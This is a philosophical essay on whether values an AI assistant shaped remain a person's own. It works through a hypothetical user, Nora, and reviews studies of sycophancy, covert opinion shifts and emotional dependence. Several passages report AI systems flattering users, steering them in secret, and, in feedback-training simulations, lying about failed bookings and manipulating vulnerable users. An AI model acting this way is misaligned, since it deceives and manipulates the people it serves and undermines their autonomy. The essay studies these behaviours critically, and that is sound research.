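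De Marco and Cyr add cases in which the manipulator is merely lucky. In one, Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that can alter people's values. His truck hits a rumble strip, a coffee cup falls on the button, and the beam hits Claudia, who is asleep on a passing bus. She wakes up and commits a murder. If Mac was on his way to someone else, the accident was so improbable that Claudia's own decision counts as the causal source. If he was on his way to Claudia, his plan counts as the source, because he would have altered her values at home anyway. It is hard to believe that Mac's destination determines whether the murder was Claudia's own doing.

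Surveys of ordinary people don't settle the matter. Most of the adults whom Mele and some psychologists asked excused Sally. This suggests that people treat history as relevant, but it doesn't show which part of it matters to them. Deery and Nahmias appeal to two other studies. Phillips and Shaw (2015) found that people blame someone less for doing what a manipulator intended than for doing something the manipulator brought about by accident. De Marco and Cyr point out that the difference was small, and that nobody in these stories had undergone a radical reversal.

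The other study is by Murray and Lombrozo. In one of their stories, someone drugs a businessman so that he desperately wants to kill somebody, and he does. In another, a nut falls into a businessman's coffee, and because he is the sort of person who would rather kill than be scalded, he flips the table over and kills the man opposite. De Marco and Cyr object that the stories differ in more than the presence of a manipulator. The drug changes the first man a great deal, while the nut only reveals what the second was already like. Another limitation is that participants in both studies judged blame or responsibility, and people might answer differently if asked whether a value was the person's own.

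Another agent's involvement seems to matter more for autonomy than for responsibility. Self-rule contrasts with rule by somebody else, not with bad weather, and only an agent can violate a person's autonomy. But this mostly explains why the dean owes Beth an apology. If a storm had made her indifferent to her old life, her friends would have just as much reason to wonder whether the new one was really hers.

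### Does anyone have to intend it?

History B involves a developer that never planned to change Nora. Graff (2025) discusses a similar case in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Alice is at home one evening, scrolling through a fictional social network called Sharely. It shows her photo after photo of friends at parties, and she grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then it shows her an ad for concert tickets, and she buys two. The feed's algorithm receives a reward when users stay longer and click on more ads. It has learned that people like Alice tend to click on this kind of ad after seeing such photos, especially in the evening.

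The usual accounts of manipulation require an intention, or at least a disrespectful attitude, and Graff can't identify either in Alice's case, even though it is natural to think that Sharely manipulated her. Possibly no employee foresaw what would happen to Alice. It is controversial whether a company can have intentions beyond those of its staff, and even more controversial whether an algorithm has intentions.

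Pepp and colleagues suggest looking instead at why the behaviour occurs. On their proposal, it manipulates someone only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on her or on people like her. This distinguishes the feed from Alice's friend Brandon, who might happen to invite her to the same concert while she is feeling insecure, but would have asked her anyway. The proposal gives a less clear answer about history B. The assistant praised Nora's projects because such praise tends to please people, not because it tends to draw them away from choirs. So it may have manipulated her into enjoying the conversation without manipulating her into giving up singing. In history C, the assistant behaved as it did because that behaviour tended to draw her away from the choir.

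Graff thinks the outputs of such algorithms are often too hard to explain for this test to be much use, and compares wrongful influence to negligence. On this view, influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and whoever exercises it could refrain. A housing company wrongs its tenants if a building it neglected collapses on them, whatever it intended. By this standard, the developer in history B probably wronged Nora, since it could have foreseen that training on approval would favour what pleased people over what helped them think.

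This is a convincing account of the wrong, but it doesn't settle whether Nora's endorsement has less authority. Graff also uses the example of asbestos, where exposing people to the danger wrongs them whether or not they fall ill. Similarly, Nora's values may be fully her own even though the developer was careless with them. To find out whether they are, we need to know what the influence did to her.

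Graff holds that an autonomous person must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and that her reasons must fit with her wider commitments and plans. Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Going to one concert instead hardly matters, but if Sharely keeps reaching her when she feels insecure, how she spends her evenings will no longer follow from anything she has decided. Graff adds that Alice might then begin to doubt her commitment to French, and eventually stop thinking of herself as someone who is curious about languages.

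Something like this may already have happened to Nora. Her evenings now fit her commitments because the commitments have changed. If we apply Graff's requirement only to the present, she meets it for the same reason she meets Frankfurt's. Applying it to last spring is more revealing. If she began to skip rehearsals while she still cared about the choir, and came to care less because she kept skipping them, then her commitment gave way to a habit she had never decided on.

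Some philosophers object that ordinary surroundings are full of influences that don't help anyone think, such as shop windows, and that we don't question people's choices because of them. Graff replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that these algorithms put it at more risk than daily life does. They can detect passing moods and exploit them without restraint. A Facebook document leaked in 2017 described working out from teenagers' activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", although the company denied using this to target advertisements. An assistant that Nora confides in would not need to infer her moods from her activity, because she would tell it how she feels.

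Influence that nobody intended can also do a person good. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) considers how recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online, affect two parts of authenticity. The first, which Brown takes from Frankfurt, is how well a person's actions align with what she reflectively wants. The second is how well she understands herself.

Brown is critical on the first point. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), participants could set limits on their screen time that were hard to override. With no incentive, 78 percent set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks, which suggests that people had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Brown thinks recommenders encourage this because they learn from behaviour, which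 is poor evidence of what people reflectively want. Someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it merely eye-catching, or looked away because his spouse was talking to him.

The assistant in history B learned in much the same way. Nora talked longest about her projects, but that could have been because they were going badly, and she may have had little to say about the choir because singing doesn't need much discussion.

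Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. Hao, one of his invented characters, is a bisexual man who married a woman in his twenties and has rarely thought about his attraction to men since. He notices that his feed is full of content for LGBTQ+ people, concludes that he must behave like one of them, and decides to explore this side of himself. Farah sees herself as a progressive Muslim and is annoyed to find her feed full of content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and reduces contact with her conservative relatives. But the algorithm may have chosen that content because of her neighbourhood rather than her behaviour, in which case she is trying to overcome a trait she doesn't have.

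When Nora tells her friends that the assistant helped her find out what she cares about, she could be like Hao or like Farah. In history A, she is like Hao at his best. Brown stresses that Hao doesn't let the algorithm decide who he is. It raises a question, which he answers himself, partly from what he already knows. In history B, Nora may have taken warm replies as a sign that her projects suited her, when the warmth came from training that rewarded pleasing people. That makes her more like Farah, even if she ends up happy with the result. So an influence can count against an endorsement even if nobody intended it, and a person can fairly ask whether her beliefs about herself rest on a mistake.

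### Can slow influence through reasons undermine autonomy?

Reasons also help explain the difference between the new mother and Natalie. The mother's values changed because she met her child, who is worth caring about. The storm gave Natalie no reason to value anything. The party-goer is harder to explain this way, since hormones aren't reasons, but he can still notice the change and ask himself whether he misses the parties.

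Most education gives people reasons and leaves them time to think about them, as did the assistant in history A. This kind of influence can still do harm, and Graff describes a case in which a good reason does so. Robert Noggle, a philosopher who writes about manipulation, imagines a friend who vividly describes starving children in Rwanda so that Noggle will give their suffering its proper weight. Usually there is nothing wrong with that. But suppose that Noggle has little money for charity and has decided, after long thought, to give it to the World Wildlife Fund. The friend knows this and describes the children anyway. The children's hunger is a real reason to give, but the friend has made it harder for Noggle to follow his own priorities.

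Graff notes that a series of choices, each made for a good reason, can add up to a way of life that the person feels alienated from. Suppose that in history C the assistant reminded Nora every Thursday, an hour before rehearsal, how close she was to finishing a chapter. Every reminder might have been true, and skipping rehearsal on any one Thursday might have been sensible.

A more extreme example comes from Pérez de Calleja (2019), in *Autonomy and Indoctrination*, which discusses the techniques that the Islamic State used to recruit young people. The recruits did a good deal of reasoning, and they endorsed their new views on reflection. The argument is roughly this:

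1. The recruits are not governing themselves when they adopt and endorse these views, or even the very first of them.
2. The main accounts that give weight to a person's history can't explain why not.
3. So if autonomy has historical conditions at all, there must be another one, and it concerns emotions.

According to Pérez de Calleja, the accounts that fail include those of Rousseau and Piaget, the contemporary historical accounts, and relational accounts, which make autonomy depend partly on a person's relationships with others. Mele's account has trouble because, as with Nora, it is hard to argue that an influence bypassed a person's capacity to assess her values if she spent weeks using that capacity.

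The new condition covers a person's emotional state and dispositions and her "web of emotional dependencies". On this view, a recruit's emotional needs come to limit what conclusions she can reach, including which of her own desires she can endorse or reject. If a lonely girl feels wanted only by people who share the doctrine, she can really reflect on an objection to it, but her need for them leaves her hardly able to accept it.

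Frankfurt's followers would say that the recruits are autonomous if they wholeheartedly endorse what they believe. Pérez de Calleja suggests that even Frankfurt's followers might be troubled by needs that limit a person's reasoning in this way. That seems right, because such needs are often still present. We can see that a recruit needs her beliefs too much to give them up, even if we don't know how she came to hold them.

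Pérez de Calleja claims only that the techniques undermine the recruits' autonomy, and leaves open whether the recruits deserve blame. A reader who thinks recruits should answer for what they do can therefore still accept the argument.

But emotional dependence is a normal part of how people come to value things. A boy learns to love poetry because he adores his teacher. A widower starts going to church because the congregation brings him meals, and after a year he believes. Pérez de Calleja does not want to disqualify such endorsements, and denies that autonomy requires either emotional independence from other people or detachment from one's beliefs. An account of autonomy therefore has to distinguish needing people from being unable to disagree with them. One way is to ask what would happen if the person changed his mind. The widower is free to lose his faith if the congregation would still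 bring him meals. If it would drop him, and he has nobody else, his belief looks more like the recruit's.

The emotional condition is only a tentative sketch, and it leaves open how strong a need must be before it disqualifies anyone. It does suggest asking how much Nora needed the assistant's warmth, which has little to do with whether anyone deceived her. In history B the assistant was much warmer about her projects than about the choir. If she had plenty of company and merely enjoyed the praise, she could have done without it. If she looked forward to those conversations all day, then doubting her projects also meant risking the loss of that warmth. The change in her values may have made this worse, because she relied more on the assistant as she saw her friends less.

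Nora's endorsement in History A is also open to some doubt. The assistant gave her honest reasons on both sides, but if she had come to dread evenings without it, she might not have been able to choose the choir, however fairly it presented the choice. Nothing in the story suggests she felt this dread, and an assistant that was equally warm about both options would have made it less likely.

History A ranks best under all four criteria. Their results differ most for history B, in which the assistant changed Nora although no one wanted to change her.

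| Dividing line | History A: open answers | History B: slanted praise that nobody intended | History C: secret steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does history remove ownership or reduce it? (Cyr's view, extended to autonomy) | Her values are largely her own, because she weighed the change herself. | They are less fully her own, because she had less control over the change. | They are less fully her own, and less so than in B only if the steering left her with less control. |
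| Was an agent behind the change? (the views that De Marco and Cyr discuss) | No. | No. The developer had no plan for her. | Yes. On Deery and Nahmias's test, this counts against her endorsement only if the steering would have survived a good concert. |
| Can influence count without an intention? (Graff and Brown) | Nothing counts against her endorsement. | Yes. The developer was probably careless, and Nora may have misread the praise as insight into herself. | The operator did intend it, so the question doesn't arise. |
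| Can slow influence through reasons count? (Pérez de Calleja) | Only if she depended on the assistant too much to choose the choir. | Yes, if she needed its warmth and doubting her projects would have cost her that warmth. | Yes, on the same condition. True but one-sided reminders may also count, on Graff's view. |

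## Experiments on AI influence and on what people then approve

Nora's story depends on the assumption that an AI system can change what someone values without the person noticing how, and that the person may approve of the result anyway. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on real people. Their results are relevant to how realistic history B is, and to whether anyone could apply Christman's test or Mele's conditions to an actual person. They can't be used to settle the choice between structural and historical accounts, because the two sides could agree on every fact about Nora's year and still disagree about whose values she ended up with.

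Most experiments have measured changes in people's opinions and their approval of the chatbot, whereas Nora's case concerns a change in her values and her approval of that change. An opinion is a view on a particular question, such as whether the death penalty should be legal, while a value guides someone's choices in many situations, as the choir once guided how Nora arranged her week. People can approve of a chatbot or its reply without having considered whether they are glad to think as they now do.

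### Opinions that shift without people noticing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions these people expressed in their posts. It also shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

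A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University later ran a similar experiment with more than 2,500 participants, as Science News Explores' *Sneaky* reports. Participants answered questions about political and social issues while an autocomplete tool suggested answers that favoured one side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, even if they used none of the suggested text. They tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their views had changed. For a second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks beforehand so they could compare each person's views before and after, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

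An autocomplete suggestion offers a conclusion with hardly any argument, so a person who absorbs it has had little to assess. This looks more like bypassing than anything in Nora's three histories does. But a slightly altered opinion about the death penalty is presumably easy to change back, so on Mele's 1995 theory nobody is compelled* to have it. A structuralist would also need more evidence than a survey answer, since people can hold an opinion without endorsing it.

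Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, is closer to what happened to Nora in history B. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

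They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality than the other group did, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In another of the experiments, 801 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that they were told came from either a person or an AI. They trusted the reply less when they thought an AI wrote it, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. So a person's opinion of an adviser can be a poor guide to how much the adviser has changed her judgment, which is a reason not to rely on Nora's high opinion of her assistant.

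Cheng's team did not include a neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) helps here by comparing both a sycophantic chatbot and an ordinary one with a control group. The sycophantic chatbot widened the gap in confidence between people who leaned in opposite directions by about 15 percent, while the ordinary one narrowed it by about 9 percent. Flattery therefore seems to have an effect of its own, and an ordinary conversation may leave people less sure of their initial views, which is roughly how Nora's histories B and A differ.

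The agreeable chatbot in Cheng's study was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. Participants who used it therefore had less of the information that Mele's informed reflection requires. They still knew that the other person existed, and eight rounds of chat hardly prevented them from thinking about that person later. A structuralist could add that somebody who is now more certain she was right may hold a view that fits the rest of her character.

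### Wanting an AI more and liking it less

A single conversation can't show how an attachment develops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, and assigned each participant one version at random. The coldest version was formal and avoided any relationship, while the warmest joked, claimed feelings and took a personal interest in the user.

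The team wanted to separate liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone with an addiction can crave a drug that no longer gives him much pleasure.

At first people found the warmer models more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had the warmer models were sadder when the conversations ended, by 6 points over the month, and this sadness grew. After four weeks they said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, its warmth made no significant difference to these plans a month later. People felt less and less that the AI understood them, and the warmer models brought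 no discernible benefit to their emotional or social health.

Kirk's team used sadness at the end of conversations as its main sign of wanting. This choice is debatable because most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and it is normal to be a little sad when something ends. But there was also a behavioural sign, as 44 percent of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end of the study. Participants were about twice as likely to do this as people who had met it only once. Attachment to a particular model can be much stronger than this, judging by the protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

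A person can want and like something without endorsing it, like a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but wishes he did not want them. A participant who missed her AI companion may have been glad of the attachment or embarrassed by it. The researchers did not ask which, so a structuralist can't tell from the results whether the attachment was her own.

Distinguishing wanting from liking would not reveal anything wrong with Nora either. The researchers tracked changes in both and found that 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they considered a signal of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model rather than a cold one. But in the largest group, 45 percent of participants, wanting and liking increased together. Nora enjoys her evenings with the assistant and looks forward to them, so she would probably belong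 to that group in all three histories.

The study is more useful for Pérez de Calleja's emotional condition, because it shows that a month of warm conversation can create some of the need that the condition is about. The six-point difference is modest, though, and the researchers did not test whether attached participants found it harder to disagree with the AI.

Other long studies found mixed changes in how people feel about AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group felt closer to a chatbot and found it more useful as the sessions went on. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people for over a year, during which their ratings of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. Their positive attitudes to AI weakened, much as Kirk's team found, but so did their negative ones. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show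 whether using AI caused any of these changes. This matters because in a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, discussed in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the kinds of chatbot and conversation that the researchers assigned at random made no significant difference.

Nora gave up a choir, so the effects of AI on how people feel about human company matter more for her. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none at all. The chatbot users had twelve conversations about personal advice over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*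 (2026) reports that sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In the laboratory experiments, participants chose immediately after the conversation, so their choice may have reflected a passing mood.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested the opposite change. The researchers recruited Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, then blocked AI assistants in the browsers of a randomly chosen group. That group became less lonely and socialized more. Nora could try a similar break, but seeing more of her friends during it would not necessarily mean she had changed her mind about how much friends matter.

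### Changes of value are harder to find

Attitudes to the death penalty may express a person's values, and a growing taste for AI companionship might in time become one. Neither change is much like replacing something a person had arranged her life around. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a deeper change than the studies of single opinions do, since moral values apply to many situations. Because the change lasts, it also can't be mere politeness towards a chatbot that has just spoken. Still, Nora's way of life has changed, whereas people can judge actions by somewhat different standards without living very differently.

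In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for signs that it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. They count a value judgment as distorted if it is not true to the person's own values. A conversation had the potential to distort value judgments if the user handed moral questions over to Claude, for example by repeatedly asking whether her partner was a bad person and accepting the answer.

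Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of some kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but detected no distorted value judgments.

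This is weak evidence that AI systems do not change people's values. The researchers point out that their method could detect a distortion of values only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Some users did this after sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". This kind of regret is close to alienation in Christman's sense. But someone who is happy with how she has changed doesn't express regret, so the method detects people who would fail Christman's test but misses people who might fail Mele's.

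It would also miss history B because the researchers rated each conversation separately. Any one of Nora's evenings would probably have looked harmless, and a reviewer who read only that evening's replies might well have called the assistant encouraging.

None of these studies seems to have tested whether people could have shed their new attitudes, as applying Mele's 1995 condition would require. Researchers could test this fairly easily in a long trial by giving some participants several weeks of good arguments for their old view and seeing whether they returned to it.

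### How training can reward influence

History B depends on training that rewards approval. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it using ratings of its replies. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will rate highly, then adjust the assistant to produce more such replies. A reply can get a high rating because it is useful, but also because it flatters the user, hides a mistake from her or persuades her to want something the assistant is good at providing. If the ratings are the same, the training rewards all of these replies equally.

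Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulations that training a model on user feedback can lead it to manipulate and deceive users. They began with a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other models played its users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on conversations that had received especially good or bad ratings, and harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The model learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when they heard about an error. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

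Most users would presumably not reward this, so the researchers tried a population of simulated users in which only 2 percent were easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Having another model filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, the experiment shows what a model can learn from such people but doesn't measure how common they are.

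One of the simulations also bears on whether unintended influence can be manipulation. The users in it were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as try smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and gave the model better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks because doing so changed what users decided. This counts as manipulation on the proposal by Pepp and colleagues, even though nobody intended it. Nora's assistant in history B would be more like the simulated model if Nora had given it better ratings on evenings when she skipped rehearsal and had more to talk about.

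Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had actually made a judgment or acted against her own values. These signs often included regret, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the researchers identified the cases. Even so, the comparison suggests that whether people approve of a conversation can depend on whether they have discovered what was wrong with it.

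Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-up ratings alone, so Sharma's team also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, sampled 32 replies to each, and selected those the preference model rated highest. This didn't much change how often replies took over the user's judgment, so such a preference model is better than raw ratings but doesn't correct the problem.

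Ratings taken after one conversation would also lead a developer to greatly overestimate how much more people would enjoy Kirk's warm models than the cold ones a month later. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be part of the reason, but they did not test this.

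Each step in history B therefore has some evidence behind it. People approve of flattery, training on approval can teach a model to flatter, and flattery affects people's judgment. No study follows one system through all of these steps to a lasting change in its users' values.

### What people think when they learn about the influence

Christman's 1991 conditions require that a person would not have resisted an influence if she had attended to it. Experiments that warn people about an influence come fairly close to testing this, because the warning makes them attend to it. Mor Naaman, a member of Williams-Ceci's team, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias both before and after, "and nothing helped". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for short conversations about a personal problem.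 The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on them.

The size of the shift in participants' attitudes doesn't show whether they minded the influence, because someone can resist an influence, in Christman's sense, and still be changed by it. If participants tried to discount the biased suggestions and changed their minds anyway, their new opinions fail his 1991 test, but those opinions may pass if participants saw the warning and didn't care.

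*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes closer to measuring resistance. Its 1,500 participants talked to a persuasive chatbot with no label, with a label identifying it as an AI, or with a label that also disclosed the intent to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. Among people who saw this disclosure, 15.5 percent explicitly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.5 percent of those who saw only the AI label and 7.1 percent of those who saw no label.

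The disclosure may have worked better than other warnings because people learned what the chatbot was trying to do and could argue back in conversation. If so, telling Nora about the operator's instruction in history C might well have protected her. In history B no one had such an aim, so the developer could only have told her that the assistant tended to praise whatever kept her talking. That warning is more like the ones that failed.

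Christman's later test instead requires a person's reaction to a trait once she knows how she came to have it. Few studies measure this. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng's team explain that participants learned which chatbot they had talked to only after answering all the questions. The researchers suggest that people might like sycophancy less once they can see it, but they did not ask participants, after telling them, whether they still thought they had been in the right.

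*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that did let people reconsider. The 2,012 participants shopped for a book, in most conditions with a chatbot's help, and the researchers had secretly chosen some of the books to promote. Participants could keep the book they selected or exchange it for a dollar. The researchers then revealed the experiment's real purpose and the promoted books, and offered the same choice again. In the conditions where the chatbot tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

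Only a few people changed their minds when they learned the history, which fits the guess that Nora would probably pass Christman's later test in history B. The support is slight, because keeping a book takes very little commitment. One person might be annoyed about the sales pitch and still want to read the book. Another might feel foolish about the choice but not think it worth a dollar to undo. Neither reaction is much evidence of whether someone could still fit a whole way of life into an acceptable story about herself.

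Other researchers have asked people to reconsider advice or to judge the influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated a manipulative chatbot's advice for qualities such as accuracy and bias, and said whether they planned to act on it. They answered the same questions again after learning the chatbot's hidden incentive. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) asked people whether the hidden incentive was morally wrong, which is a different question from whether they still stood behind their own beliefs.

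The interview method in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) would suit Christman's test better. People who had talked with a chatbot called Day first said who they thought had been steering the conversation. The interviewers then revealed the chatbot's strategies in stages. In a similar interview, Nora could first explain why she left the choir, then see how often the assistant had praised her projects, and finally learn about the training. The interviewer could then tell which fact, if any, changed her mind.

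But an interviewer would have to ask about higher-order endorsement, for example whether people are glad to have a desire, or whether they want it to go on moving them now that they know where it came from. In the studies that reveal an influence, researchers mostly ask about a purchase, a piece of advice or someone else's motives, and none of these studies seems to measure higher-order endorsement. The experiments have hardly tested claims like Nora's, that the assistant helped her find out what she cares about.

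### Defending answers one never gave

Asking people directly can also mislead, because they may be wrong about what they thought before and sincerely defend the mistaken version. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and controversies in the news. They used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers, then asked people to explain their views. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

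Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did the same with voters during a Swedish election campaign. On issues that divided the left from the right, they switched people's answers to those of the other side. The voters detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback of this kind can also make Americans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. The paper proposes that people treat their own survey answers as evidence about themselves, and infer what their reasons must have been.

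If they are right, reflection partly consists of interpreting oneself, and that interpretation can start from a false record. This is a problem for any account of autonomy that relies on a person's approval. Someone who defends an answer she never gave seems to endorse it, but nobody would say that an experimenter made it her own view by swapping two pieces of paper.

A structuralist can reply that a few sincere sentences do not amount to wholeheartedness, and that a minute-old opinion is probably not as well integrated as Frankfurt required. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), a study from Argentina, gives this reply some support. People were less confident about answers the experimenters had altered, even when they did not notice the change. Unlike in Sweden, altering the answers did not change how people intended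 to vote. So these people did not fully accept the new opinion, and a careful structural test might have detected that.

Nora's new values would be much harder to detect this way, because she has actually lived by them. She also has good evidence that she likes solitary work, since she does it most evenings and enjoys it. Choice blindness gives no reason to think she is making this up.

It gives more reason to doubt her account of the past. She says the assistant helped her discover what she cared about, which implies she cared about solitary work all along. She may believe this because it makes sense of how she lives now, just as the people in the Swedish experiments made sense of the answers in front of them. Mele's philosopher Beth explains her change in much the same way.

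This is a particular problem for Christman's test, which depends on what Nora is told about how her values arose. Suppose she asks the assistant to remind her why she left the choir, and it replies that rehearsals had been exhausting her since the winter. Even if that is false, she might accept it and give several good reasons why rehearsals are exhausting. Her friends could make the opposite mistake by telling her that she had never been happier than in the choir. Before listening to either, she would do well to read what she wrote about singing at the time.

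## Whether an AI may rely on approval it has produced

Suppose that in October Nora asks the assistant to plan her week. It keeps Thursday evening free for her project because she has often told it that this is how she wants to live. That seems fine in all three histories. But the assistant, or the company behind it, could also take her gratitude as proof that a year of its influence did her good, or even as permission to keep influencing her in the same way, this time about how often she sees her sister. Her approval may be a good reason to keep Thursday free but a poor reason to draw either conclusion.

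### Two reasons to go by what someone approves of

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody may coerce a competent adult for her own good. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two separate arguments in the book. The first, about evidence, is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so people who overrule her will usually get it wrong. The second, about what it means to be a person, is that a man's way of arranging his life is best, as Mill wrote, "because it is his own mode", whether or not it is the wisest.

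We sometimes treat a person's endorsement as settling, or helping to settle, which values are her own. Frankfurt, Mele and Christman argue about this use. At other times we treat her endorsement as evidence that something was good for her. A football supporter may wholeheartedly endorse his devotion to a club that has made him miserable for thirty years. The devotion is surely his own, but his endorsement is weak evidence that it has been good for him.

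So a structuralist can hold that Nora's wholehearted approval makes her new values her own and still doubt that the approval proves anything about the assistant. Dworkin quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's complaint that Mill imagined everyone as a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires, "not liable to be artificially stimulated by external influences". The complaint weakens Mill's argument about evidence more than his argument about persons. Nora still knows better than anyone how she feels on a Thursday evening, but she is not especially well placed to know whether she would have been happier if the assistant had left her alone.

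### How much her approval proves

The value of Nora's approval as evidence depends on how likely she would have been to approve if the influence had been bad for her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI's influence was good for 100 of 200 people like Nora and bad for the other 100. A friend who knows only this should give even odds that it was good for Nora.

Now suppose that 90 of the people the influence was good for approve of it, and so do 85 of the people it was bad for, because whatever changed their values also changed the standards they judge by. The influence was then good for 90 of the 175 people who approve, or about 51 percent, so learning that Nora approves should move the friend from 50 percent to 51. If only 30 of the people it was bad for approved, it would have been good for 75 percent of the 120 who approved. Nora's approval would then be much stronger evidence that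 the influence was good for her, even if she said the same thing.

Under the less favourable numbers, her friend would learn more from a complaint than from a compliment. Ten people complain although the influence was good for them, and 15 complain because it was bad for them, so a complaint lowers the chance that the influence was good from 50 percent to 40. A developer would therefore be wrong to let one complaint cancel one compliment.

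A high rate of approval means little by itself. A company may truthfully report that 90 percent of its users are glad of how its assistant changed them, but we also need to know how many would be glad if it had changed them for the worse. Asking Nora again every month doesn't help much, since the same influence lies behind each answer. Asking her after several weeks without the assistant, or after she has seen how it distributed its praise, would help more, because a bad influence is less likely to survive those conditions. Christman wants people to reflect under varied conditions because he cares whether their values are their own, but a structuralist also has reason to want this, because approval given under varied conditions is better evidence.

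In history A the assistant warned Nora that she might miss singing. If leaving the choir had been a mistake, she would have had a fair chance of noticing, so her approval is some evidence that it wasn't. In history C the assistant had instructions to steer her and every reason to keep her content, so she is more like the people who would approve either way. History B is probably closer to C than to A. Nobody has measured these two rates for changes in people's values. But Cheng's participants put more trust in the chatbot that flattered them, and Claude's users gave more thumbs up than usual to conversations that could distort their judgment, so approval after bad influence is probably not rare.

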